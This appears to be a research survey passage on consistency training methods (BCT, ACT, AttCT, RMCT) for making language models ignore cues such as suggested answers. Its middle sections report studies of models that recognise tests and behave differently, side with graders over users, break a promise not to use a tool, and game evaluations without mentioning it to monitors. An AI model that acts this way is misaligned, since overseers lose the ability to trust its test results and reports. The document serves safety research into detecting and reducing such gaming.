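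With larger language models, researchers mostly use swaps for analysis. A method called *distributed alignment search* made this practical, according to Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026). It looks for the directions in activation space that best match a variable in the diagram. In the version that *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes, training changes only the assignment between the language model and the diagram, which both stay fixed. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses swaps to learn how a model represents a feature, even when the representation is not a simple direction.

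*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether swapping some of its activations would change its answer. The training changed the model's weights so that it could describe the effects of swaps, but did not require those effects to follow a diagram.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to IIT on recent language models. They trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to report their own internal signals, such as the activation of a particular neuron at a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched the true values on new text. But when the researchers changed a neuron's value, the reports often did not match the new value, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had evidently learned to estimate the value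 from other information correlated with it.

Tang and colleagues then replaced the neuron's value at random during training and used the new value as the correct report. The loss also rewarded accurate reports of natural values and penalized drift from the original model. Reports now followed the replaced values much better and remained accurate for natural ones. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was largest on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. The ability extended to word positions outside the training data, but not to other neurons or layers.

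This experiment shows that training with interventions can change which internal signal a language model relies on. However, it made the model depend on a signal, while using IIT to make a model ignore a cue would require removing a dependence. It also inserted random values instead of the activations from a second prompt that IIT uses. No published study appears to have used IIT to stop a large language model from following a user's suggestion, reacting to a name or behaving differently in a test.

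### The cost of choosing in advance

IIT requires a correct diagram. Researchers can supply one for AND or for a grid of digits because they already know how to solve those tasks, but nobody has one that predicts a chatbot's advice on a personal problem. Training a network to ignore a cue, such as a user's suggested answer, requires only a partial diagram, because the trainer can leave the path from question to answer unspecified and require only that the suggestion not affect the answer. Someone still has to decide which arrows to leave out. If some users' suggestions are good evidence, a diagram with no arrow from suggestion to answer is wrong, and a network that follows it will ignore users who are right.

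The assignment is harder to choose. In the digit task, Geiger and colleagues found that IIT worked only when each quarter of the layer lay directly above its digit, and that it was ineffective at layers near the output. In the grid task, the assignment substantially affected accuracy. The best layer for the causal proxy models was the 10th of 12 in BERT, the 8th in RoBERTa and the last in GPT-2.

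An already trained chatbot may not keep a suggestion in any one place. When Irpan and colleagues copied clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, copying them into a single layer had much less effect than copying them into all layers. A trainer could assign the suggestion to a large part of the network, but that part would probably also contain information about the question, so swapping it would change the answer for legitimate reasons. The trainer could instead choose a small part and force the model to move the suggestion there, but this might damage other abilities that use the same activations.

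Searching for the assignment automatically would reduce guesswork, but a flexible enough search can make almost any network appear to fit a diagram. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a method that needs no diagram. The network learns to predict the effects of changing its own parts, without being told what any part is for. This could help locate a cue's influence, but the trainer would still have to specify which influences to remove.

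## Models that behave differently when they appear to be tested

Developers test a language model before release to predict how it will behave in *deployment*, or real use. The prediction can be wrong if the model recognizes the tests and behaves differently in them. Researchers call the recognition *evaluation awareness* and the resulting change in behavior *evaluation gaming*. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) defines its title term as how much a behavior differs between a task that a model recognizes as a test and the same task when it looks like ordinary use. To reduce this difference, a trainer could teach the model to ignore signs of a test, just as trainers can teach it to ignore a user's suggested answer. But signs of a test are harder to isolate than a suggested answer, in the prompt and inside the model.

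### How well models recognize tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models.

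Some tests are easy for models to recognize. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own earlier work. It labeled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests.

In both experiments, the researchers asked the model directly whether it was being tested. This measures whether the model can recognize a test, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a newer model recognized tests more often than its predecessor but mentioned them less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it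 had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when their reasoning mentions being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed such remarks in the reasoning of open models and found little effect on the answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that these remarks made Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly.

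An experiment on a model's internal activations also suggests that recognizing a test affects behavior. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Anthropic suppressed several features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more often. But such a feature probably does more than detect tests, so suppressing it may have affected the model in other ways.

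Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) note in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. A test result can therefore be too favorable or too unfavorable.

Knecht and colleagues found small effects, but their results are inconclusive because they edited only the models' written reasoning, and a model can act on an unstated suspicion that it is being tested.

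### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning may cause evaluation gaming because it rewards a model for satisfying its *grader*, the program or model that scores its responses. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a model for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

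Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know how often models side with the grader against users or developers. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and transcripts, that presented the grader's preference as a fact. They did not state the preference in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or take it for a test.

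A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may also conclude that users like it. The documents therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences, and a second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party does not − rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader does not

where f is some behavior. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the other party, and zero if the documents make no difference.

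In one experiment, the behavior f was breaking a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete a coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

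| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task done | Grader wants honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% broke the promise | 9% | 78 points |

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behavior changed because it learned that the grader favored honesty, even though the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership did not.

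The other experiments used style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training progressed, whether the alternative was to side with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. How much it favored one of these alternatives over another changed much less. The trend was not uniform, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main tests.

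To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The measurements usually identified the party each version was trained to please, though on three of four tests the version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit weaknesses in its scoring. On one style choice, its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

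These results concern coding tasks and, in o3's case, unreleased versions of the model. But they suggest how an unsafe model could pass a safety test. If the test rewards honesty, a model that does whatever the grader rewards will act honestly whenever the situation looks like a test.

### Why this cue is harder to remove

A trainer can delete a suggested answer without changing the question, but signs of a test are harder to remove because they are spread throughout the prompt. Williams and colleagues read GPT-5.2's reasoning about which transcripts were tests and found that the model relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a particular file. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios where a model acts as an agent, the plausibility of the task had more effect on whether the model recognized a test than the realism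 of the setting did. A trainer cannot make a task more plausible without also changing the task.

Writing style also affects how much a conversation seems like a test. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies in a real conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Conversations with Claude models seemed the most natural, even when models from other companies judged them. The difference persisted after the researchers removed up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and had another model rewrite them.

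It is also impossible to be sure that a prompt contains no sign of a test, and a prompt's source is a poor guide to whether a model will treat it as a test. Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but also in 14.8% of its answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. It appeared in only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

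BCT trains a model to give its clean-prompt response to the cued prompt, and ACT matches activations on text that the two prompts share. Both methods have a problem when the cue is a sign of testing. If every prompt might look like a test, there is no clean response to copy. If one version of a task is an exam question and the other is a request in the middle of a long conversation, the right responses may need to differ in wording and format, even if the model should be equally honest in both.

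### Matching rates instead of responses

*Rate matching consistency training* (RMCT), the method that Imran and colleagues developed, compares only how often a chosen outcome occurs. For each prompt x, the model writes N responses. A classifier T gives each response a 1 if it shows the outcome, such as choosing the cued option, and a 0 if it does not. The average of these values is the rate p_x. Response y_i then receives the reward

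r = −(p_x − p_ref) × (T(x, y_i) − p_x)

where p_ref is the target rate, usually the rate on the clean prompt.

Suppose a model chooses the cued option in 60% of its responses to the cued prompt and 35% of its responses to the clean one. A cued-prompt response that chooses this option receives

−(0.60 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.60) = −0.10

and one that chooses another option receives

−(0.60 − 0.35) × (0 − 0.60) = +0.15

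Out of 100 responses, 60 lose 0.10 each and 40 gain 0.15 each, so the rewards add up to zero. Reinforcement learning makes the first group less likely and the second more likely, which lowers the rate. If the rate reaches 0.35, the first factor is zero and so are all the rewards. If it falls below 0.35, the signs reverse and training pushes it back up. On average, these rewards train the model to reduce half the squared difference between the two rates, apart from a small error because both rates are estimated from samples.

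Like other consistency training, RMCT does not correct mistakes the model makes on clean prompts, so even if training worked perfectly, the model here would still choose a wrong cued option 35% of the time. Matching only the rate at which the model chooses the cued option can also miss other effects of the cue. For example, a cue for B could move answers from A to C without changing how often the model chooses B. Imran and colleagues describe an extension that fixes this by adding up a separate reward for each possible answer, but they did not use it in their experiments.

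A trainer can set a target for the model's behavior even if every available prompt contains some sign of a test. Suppose a model falsifies a figure in 2% of its responses when a task looks like a test, 6% when it looks ambiguous and 10% when it looks like ordinary work. The trainer could set the target to the average, 6%, and pull the other two rates toward it. The trainer could also use the lowest rate, 2%, or the rate in the most ordinary version, 10%.

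### Following a cue and mentioning it

Imran and colleagues compared RMCT with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. In the training cue, the user gave an argument for a wrong answer and claimed to have read it somewhere. The five held-out cues came from Chua and colleagues' experiments and included a suggested answer and black squares beside the options. None of the cues indicated that the model was being tested. The training questions tested logic and common sense, while the test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark.

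The researchers counted how often adding a cue switched the model's answer to the cued one, and how many of the switched responses mentioned the cue. The table summarizes the statistically significant changes from the untrained model.

| Measure | Model | BCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the cued answer, trained cue | Llama 3.1 8B | Large fall | Smaller fall |
| | gpt-oss-20b | Large fall | Smaller fall |
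| Switches to the cued answer, held-out cues | Llama 3.1 8B | Fall | Similar fall |
| | gpt-oss-20b | No clear change | Fall |
| Mentions of the cue, trained cue | Llama 3.1 8B | Fall | No clear change |
| | gpt-oss-20b | Fall | Fall |
| Mentions of the cue, held-out cues | Llama 3.1 8B | Fall | No clear change |
| | gpt-oss-20b | Fall | Rise |

BCT did better than RMCT on the cue used in training, but RMCT did at least as well on average on the held-out cues. With gpt-oss-20b, BCT failed on the held-out cues mainly because the model became more likely to follow one of them, a wrong answer placed in its own earlier turn. This was the only multi-turn cue.

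Both methods had less effect here than BCT had in Chua and colleagues' experiments. Imran and colleagues suspect this is because the training and test questions differed in difficulty. The models got at most 18% of the test questions right even without a cue, so they were probably guessing on many, and some of the switches would have happened by chance.

BCT discourages mentions of the cue because its training responses never refer to it. If a model writes "the argument I was shown seems plausible, but", it departs from the response BCT trains it to give. RMCT's reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can discuss the argument freely. When the researchers ran BCT with clean prompts instead of cued ones, mentions stayed close to their original level, so further training on the model's own responses does not explain the drop in mentions.

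A fall in mentions would be harmless if the cue no longer influenced the model's answers. Counting only responses that switched to the cued answer only partly rules this out, because as training weakens a cue, a larger share of the remaining switches happen by chance, and there is less reason for those responses to mention the cue. The results for gpt-oss-20b on held-out cues are stronger evidence of a harmful fall, because the model mentioned those cues less often even though BCT did not clearly reduce their influence.

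RMCT may not preserve mentions either. On the trained cue, gpt-oss-20b mentioned the argument less often after RMCT. If responses that discuss the argument also tend to accept it, penalizing the answer indirectly penalizes the discussion. The researchers also counted as a mention any text that would make no sense without the cue, so their figures probably overstate how often someone unaware of the cue would notice its influence.

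RMCT needs fewer training questions than BCT but more computation. In preliminary experiments, BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to have a significant effect. RMCT had a significant effect with 64 questions, but the model wrote 128 responses to each of the two versions of every question, or 16,384 in total. In the main experiment, BCT used 4,096 training examples, half of which were ordinary instructions.

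### Why monitors need the model to mention a cue

Developers often use a second model, or *monitor*, to read a model's reasoning and report remarks about being tested. If such remarks are common in a safety test, the developer knows to distrust the result. Mentions of cues can already be rare, as Chua and colleagues found, and training that makes them rarer could remove this warning without stopping the evaluation gaming.

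In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied two models designed to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in apparent tests. The researchers repeatedly regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until no detectable remark about testing remained. The models still used type hints more often in apparent tests, by 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in the other. Because the models were deliberately taught this behavior, the experiment shows that evaluation gaming can persist without such remarks, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

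Reading the model's activations is not yet a reliable substitute. Donnelly and colleagues used their model's § symbol as a sign that the model had recognized a test, then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten probes, as well as methods that translate activations into words or answer questions about them. None consistently did better than chance. This may be partly because the symbol is an imperfect record of what the model recognized. In other cases, activations have revealed something that the text did not. Højmark and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

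### Training for the same behavior in tests and in use

The usual response to evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to recognize, but this becomes more difficult as models improve. Consistency training instead allows a model to detect that it is being tested, and even say so, as long as it behaves as it would in ordinary use. RMCT suits this approach because it does not require a clean prompt and does not directly penalize remarks about being tested. Imran and colleagues list evaluation gaming among the problems they hope to study next.

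The choice of target determines what the training does. If the goal is to make tests informative, the target should be the model's behavior in ordinary use. In the example of the falsified figures, that means raising the rate in apparent tests from 2% to 10%. A falsified response to the test version would then receive a reward of

−(0.02 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.02) = +0.078

and an honest one would receive −0.0016. The training would be teaching the model to falsify figures. This could reveal a problem that the test had hidden, and a developer could then use ordinary safety training to reduce the rate everywhere. But a developer who released the model without that second step would have made it worse. Africa and Mani's experiments, in which consistency training strengthened some existing flaws, make this risk more plausible.

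Using the average as the target instead would make the model falsify figures 6% of the time in all three versions. This would improve its ordinary behavior but worsen its behavior in tests. Test results would then accurately reflect the new model's behavior but understate how often the original model falsified figures in ordinary use.

Rare behavior is also hard to train on. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 responses to a prompt, a sample of 128 responses will contain no misbehavior 88% of the time. In that case p_x is 0 and T is 0 for every response, so every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, however high the target is.

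A more basic objection is that the model may become consistent only in the situations that someone trains or checks. The trainer has to write or collect the "ordinary" prompts, and the model may recognize them as part of training. It could then learn to behave the same way in both versions of these prompts but differently in real use. The trainer would see no difference between the two versions and conclude that the evaluation gaming had stopped. A model that tries to do what the grader wants would be especially likely to learn this behavior, because the reward favors consistency. Højmark and colleagues raise the same concern about training against misbehavior in general, since such training may change only what the model believes the grader wants.

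For these reasons, RMCT's developers do not recommend adding consistency training to the standard process for preparing models for release. They suggest training a separate copy and using it only for comparison. Suppose the original model falsifies figures in 2% of its responses to a test and the copy does so in 9%. The difference would be a reason to investigate whether the original is responding to signs of the test, but it would not prove this, because the training may have changed the copy in other ways. Similar rates would be only weak evidence that the original is not responding to such signs, since the training may not have removed the copy's sensitivity to that particular test.

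### Making tests resemble real use

Another approach is to change the tests rather than the model. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, developed a method called *deployment simulation*. They take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for misbehavior, and the researchers use the rate of each kind to forecast how often it will occur after release.

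The simulated conversations looked much more like real use than standard tests did. The researchers measured how often GPT-5.2 classified a conversation as a test, mentioned being tested for safety, and reasoned about oversight. All three rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. GPT-5.2 classified conversations in standard tests as tests 18 to 19 times as often as it did real conversations.

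The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

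Predicting exact rates was harder. For 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than an assumption of no change, but it was not more accurate overall. The largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had performed a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which the researchers think they can largely fix.

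Simulation is more difficult when a model acts as an agent, because its actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses. A second model tried to tell real transcripts from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the extra information, this fell to 11.6%.

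The method cannot replace tests designed to provoke rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, and old conversations may not test a new model's added abilities. Outside researchers lack access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT data. Detecting deception often depends on written reasoning that reveals the model's intentions, so training that discourages such reasoning could make even a realistic simulation less informative.

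## Four methods compared on the same data

The original studies of BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT used different data, models and cues, which makes their results hard to compare. They also used only cues that pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could pass by ignoring every suggestion. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained models with each of the four methods on the same questions, then tested them with both correct and wrong cues and with cues in different parts of the prompt.

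### The design

The researchers used two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered multiple-choice questions with a letter and no reasoning. A user's suggestion, such as "I believe the answer is B", came before each of the 1,213 training questions. The suggestion was right for 239 questions, about 20%. The researchers ran each method's published code three times with different random seeds.

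They measured the influence of wrong and correct cues separately:

- *Harmful-cue following* covers questions that the model answers correctly without a cue. It is the share on which the model gives a wrong option when a cue suggests that option.
- *Helpful-cue following* covers questions that the model answers wrongly without a cue. It is the share on which the model gives the correct answer when a cue suggests it.

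Ideally, training would lower only harmful-cue following. Gupta and colleagues called a method *selective* if it lowered harmful-cue following by at least 5 percentage points and lowered helpful-cue following by no more than half as much.

Before each experiment, the researchers wrote down what they expected and how they would score it. Of the 27 scored predictions, 14 held. Some of the 27 passed or failed by less than the margin of error, and the researchers wrote later predictions after seeing earlier results. They also ran many exploratory analyses without a prediction, including the most direct test of selectivity.

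### The trained cue and five others

The test questions were new, and each came with either the trained cue or one of five held-out cues from Chua and colleagues' data, such as a wrong answer planted in the model's own earlier turn or an argument for a wrong option. The table shows harmful-cue following as a percentage, and the held-out columns give the average over all five cues.

| Method | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, held-out cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, held-out cues |
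|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

Every method made the trained cue less effective, and none lowered accuracy on clean prompts by more than 5 points. The effect on held-out cues was weaker. The researchers had predicted that BCT would transfer best on Gemma, but RMCT transferred best on both models. BCT's average on Llama combines opposite changes, because the model followed its planted earlier answer less often (58.0%, down from 75.1%) but followed arguments for a wrong option more often (74.3%, up from 50.9%).

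Part of BCT's success on Gemma came from training on the model's own answers. A control trained on such answers without any cues achieved about two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue. On Llama, the same control slightly increased cue following.

RMCT's lead on Gemma is partly an artifact of the model's tendency to answer D. After RMCT, the model answered D on 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that tends to answer D will appear to resist cues for A, B and C. RMCT's reward permits this, because a model that always answers D gives the cued option equally often with and without the cue. At higher learning rates, Gemma gave the same letter almost every time, and the researchers excluded those runs.

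To correct for this preference, they shifted the original model's answers toward the letters that each trained model favored, then repeated the comparison. RMCT now lowered Gemma's following of held-out cues by 18.9 points and BCT lowered it by 16.4. On Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead, lowering it by 19.4 points, compared with 6.9 for ACT, the next best method.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

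To test selectivity directly, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. They then added a cue for either the correct answer or a wrong option that the model had not chosen. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the cued answer before and after training. The starting percentages vary because each method has its own set of qualifying questions.

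| Method | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Training reduced the influence of correct and wrong cues by about the same amount. Even before training, the models were not good at telling them apart, following correct cues only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones. Training mostly removed a general tendency to follow suggestions, which had helped when the user was right.

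A second test pooled cues from four positions in the prompt. Helpful-cue following fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as harmful-cue following, except with BCT on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55 because harmful-cue following barely fell. The models followed helpful cues more often to begin with, so that rate had further to fall. But even as a proportion of the starting rate, helpful-cue following fell at least 0.84 times as much as harmful-cue following, far above the limit of one half.

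### Why ignoring the cue is the best solution

All four methods take their target from the clean prompt, which contains no suggestion. For BCT, let p(a) be the probability that the original model gives answer a to the clean prompt, and q(a) the probability that the trained model gives it to the cued prompt. The average loss on the answer is

−Σ p(a) log q(a)

which is lowest when q equals p, whichever option the user suggests. ACT, AttCT and RMCT likewise have nothing left to correct once the activations, attention weights or answer rates match those on the clean prompt. A model that processed the question as if the suggestion were absent would therefore minimize all four.

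Suppose a model wrongly answers Mercury when asked which planet has the shortest day. If the user suggests Jupiter, which is correct, BCT still trains the model to give its saved answer, Mercury. In the training data, 144 of the 239 correct suggestions contradicted Gemma's saved answer, and 114 contradicted Llama's.

### Failed attempts to make BCT selective

Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of BCT whose targets depended on the suggestion. *Bayes-BCT* treats the suggestion as evidence that is right with probability r. It draws the target answer with probability proportional to

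p(a) × r if the user suggests a, and p(a) × (1 − r)/(K − 1) otherwise

where K is the number of options. With four options and r = 0.8, an answer that the model originally gave 10% of the time becomes the target 57% of the time if the user suggests it. An answer it gave 1% of the time becomes the target only 11% of the time. The targets therefore follow plausible suggestions more than implausible ones.

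*Gold-gated BCT* uses the answer key to choose training targets. If the model's saved answer is correct, it becomes the target. If the saved answer is wrong but the suggestion is right, the target is the correct answer. The method drops all other questions.

Neither Bayes-BCT nor gold-gated BCT selectively reduced harmful-cue following. On Gemma, ordinary BCT lowered harmful-cue following by 30.4 points and helpful-cue following by 38.4. Bayes-BCT with r = 0.8 lowered them by 19.1 and 27.6 points, and gold-gated BCT by 22.9 and 24.3. On Llama, neither modified version clearly reduced harmful-cue following across the four positions.

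One likely problem with Bayes-BCT is that it assumed 80% of suggestions were right when only 20% were, so many of its targets endorsed wrong suggestions. Lowering this assumed rate, r, to 0.5 didn't help. Gold-gated BCT avoids this problem, but right and wrong suggestions are worded alike, so the model has to judge whether the suggested answer is correct. A few hundred one-letter targets may not be enough to teach that.

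Another set of changes made BCT much stronger but not selective. In the main comparison, BCT also trained the model to predict the prompt, which made up most of the tokens in the loss. The researchers removed the prompt from the loss, dropped the ordinary instructions mixed into the training data, and used a learning rate ten times as high. BCT then did better than any other method on Gemma's held-out cues, with harmful-cue following at 19.3%. But across the four positions, helpful-cue following fell by 65.2 points, more than the 56.5-point fall in harmful-cue following. The ranking of the methods therefore depends heavily on the training settings.

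### Where the cue appears in the prompt

To test the effect of position, the researchers placed six wordings of the suggestion at four points in each prompt: before the question, between the question and the options, just after the options, and after the instruction to answer with a letter. Training had used only the first position. The table shows the percentage of harmful-cue following that each method removed.

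| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama, BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| Llama, ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

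ACT and AttCT had almost no effect on how often the models followed a suggestion at the end of the prompt, and BCT made Llama more likely to follow one. RMCT had the strongest result on Llama, but its apparent success on Gemma came largely from the preference for D. Under a stricter count that corrects for this preference, RMCT removed only 18% of Gemma's cue following when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end, less than BCT did.

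Late suggestions were also more persuasive to begin with, but that does not explain why training reduced their influence less. The original Gemma model followed 49% of wrong suggestions placed before the question and 88% of those placed at the end. When Gupta and colleagues compared only cues that had started out about equally persuasive, ACT on Llama removed 82% of cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. Before the options, unfamiliar wordings lost about as much influence as familiar ones, so position mattered more than wording.

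A late suggestion, like a prefill attack, leaves the activations on the earlier text unchanged. ACT may therefore have little to correct.

Training BCT with suggestions at all four positions fixed much of the problem. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, this training reduced Gemma's following of harmful cues by 93% and Llama's by 55%. On Llama, however, the reduction for suggestions placed before the question fell from 72% to 38%, and the method was still not selective.

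### The attention heads that carry cues

Training can stop a model from following a cue by removing the mechanism that carries the cue to the answer, or by reducing how much of the cue's influence gets through. To find out which had happened, the researchers needed to know the mechanism, which Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) had traced to a few attention heads in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. On questions where a cue had changed a correct answer to a wrong one, Gupta, Zhang and Jin patched one head at a time at the end of the prompt to find the heads that restored the correct answer.

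Patching the eight most effective heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The most effective heads were largely the same for four kinds of cue. Some of them, called *readers*, attend mainly to the letter of the cued option. Others, called *writers*, attend mainly to other tokens but have a large effect on the answer.

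These heads already exist in base models, most of which follow cues when the question appears as plain text. Fine-tuning a base Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues made it follow cues in chat format about as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Cue following can therefore arise without training that rewards agreement, though the final reinforcement learning stage increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons.

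Gupta and colleagues then patched seven such heads in the trained Gemma models and three in the trained Llama models. Restoring the clean values corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue errors, while patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. In the original models, patching the known heads had corrected 82% of errors in Gemma and 65% in Llama. Most of the remaining errors involved held-out cues, which training had affected less. For the trained cue alone, patching the heads corrected 72% to 97% of errors, though one case had only five errors to correct.

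So when a suggestion still influences the model after training, it mostly does so through the same heads. To find out what had changed on the questions that training fixed, the researchers used a *layer swap*. They divided each model's layers into four blocks: two before the known heads, one containing them and one after. They then copied the trained model's attention weights for one block into the original model and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced.

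For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the blocks before the heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the block after them reproduced at most 8%. The shares can add up to more than 100% because two blocks can each correct the same error. Both methods therefore seem to act mainly on what reaches the heads. In line with this, Gemma's reader heads attended about a fifth less to the trained cue on questions that ACT or AttCT had fixed, and almost as much as before on questions where the cue still influenced the answer.

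BCT gave a similar result on Gemma. On Llama, the block after the heads reproduced 25% of BCT's improvement, above the 15% upper limit the researchers had set. The swap could not test RMCT, which also trained weights outside the attention layers.

Irpan et al. and Gautam et al. had concluded that BCT learns a different solution from methods that match internal values. The new results do not rule this out, since different weight changes could leave the model using the same heads.

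### Further training

A mechanism that remains in the model could regain its influence during later training. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 2,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to cues. Harmful-cue following rose in all the trained models, for example from 11.6% to 18.5% in Gemma after BCT and from 4.2% to 19.2% in Llama after RMCT. But it also rose in the original models, from 49.0% to 58.9% in Gemma and from 55.5% to 69.9% in Llama, so most of the increase seems to be a general effect of this fine-tuning. Every trained model still followed the cue less than its original did.

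### How far the comparison reaches

Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones may be better at judging whether a suggestion is right. One-letter answers also give a model no chance to reason about the suggestion, and BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering. The known heads contribute only modestly to sycophancy in free-form answers, so the findings about them may not apply to ordinary conversation.

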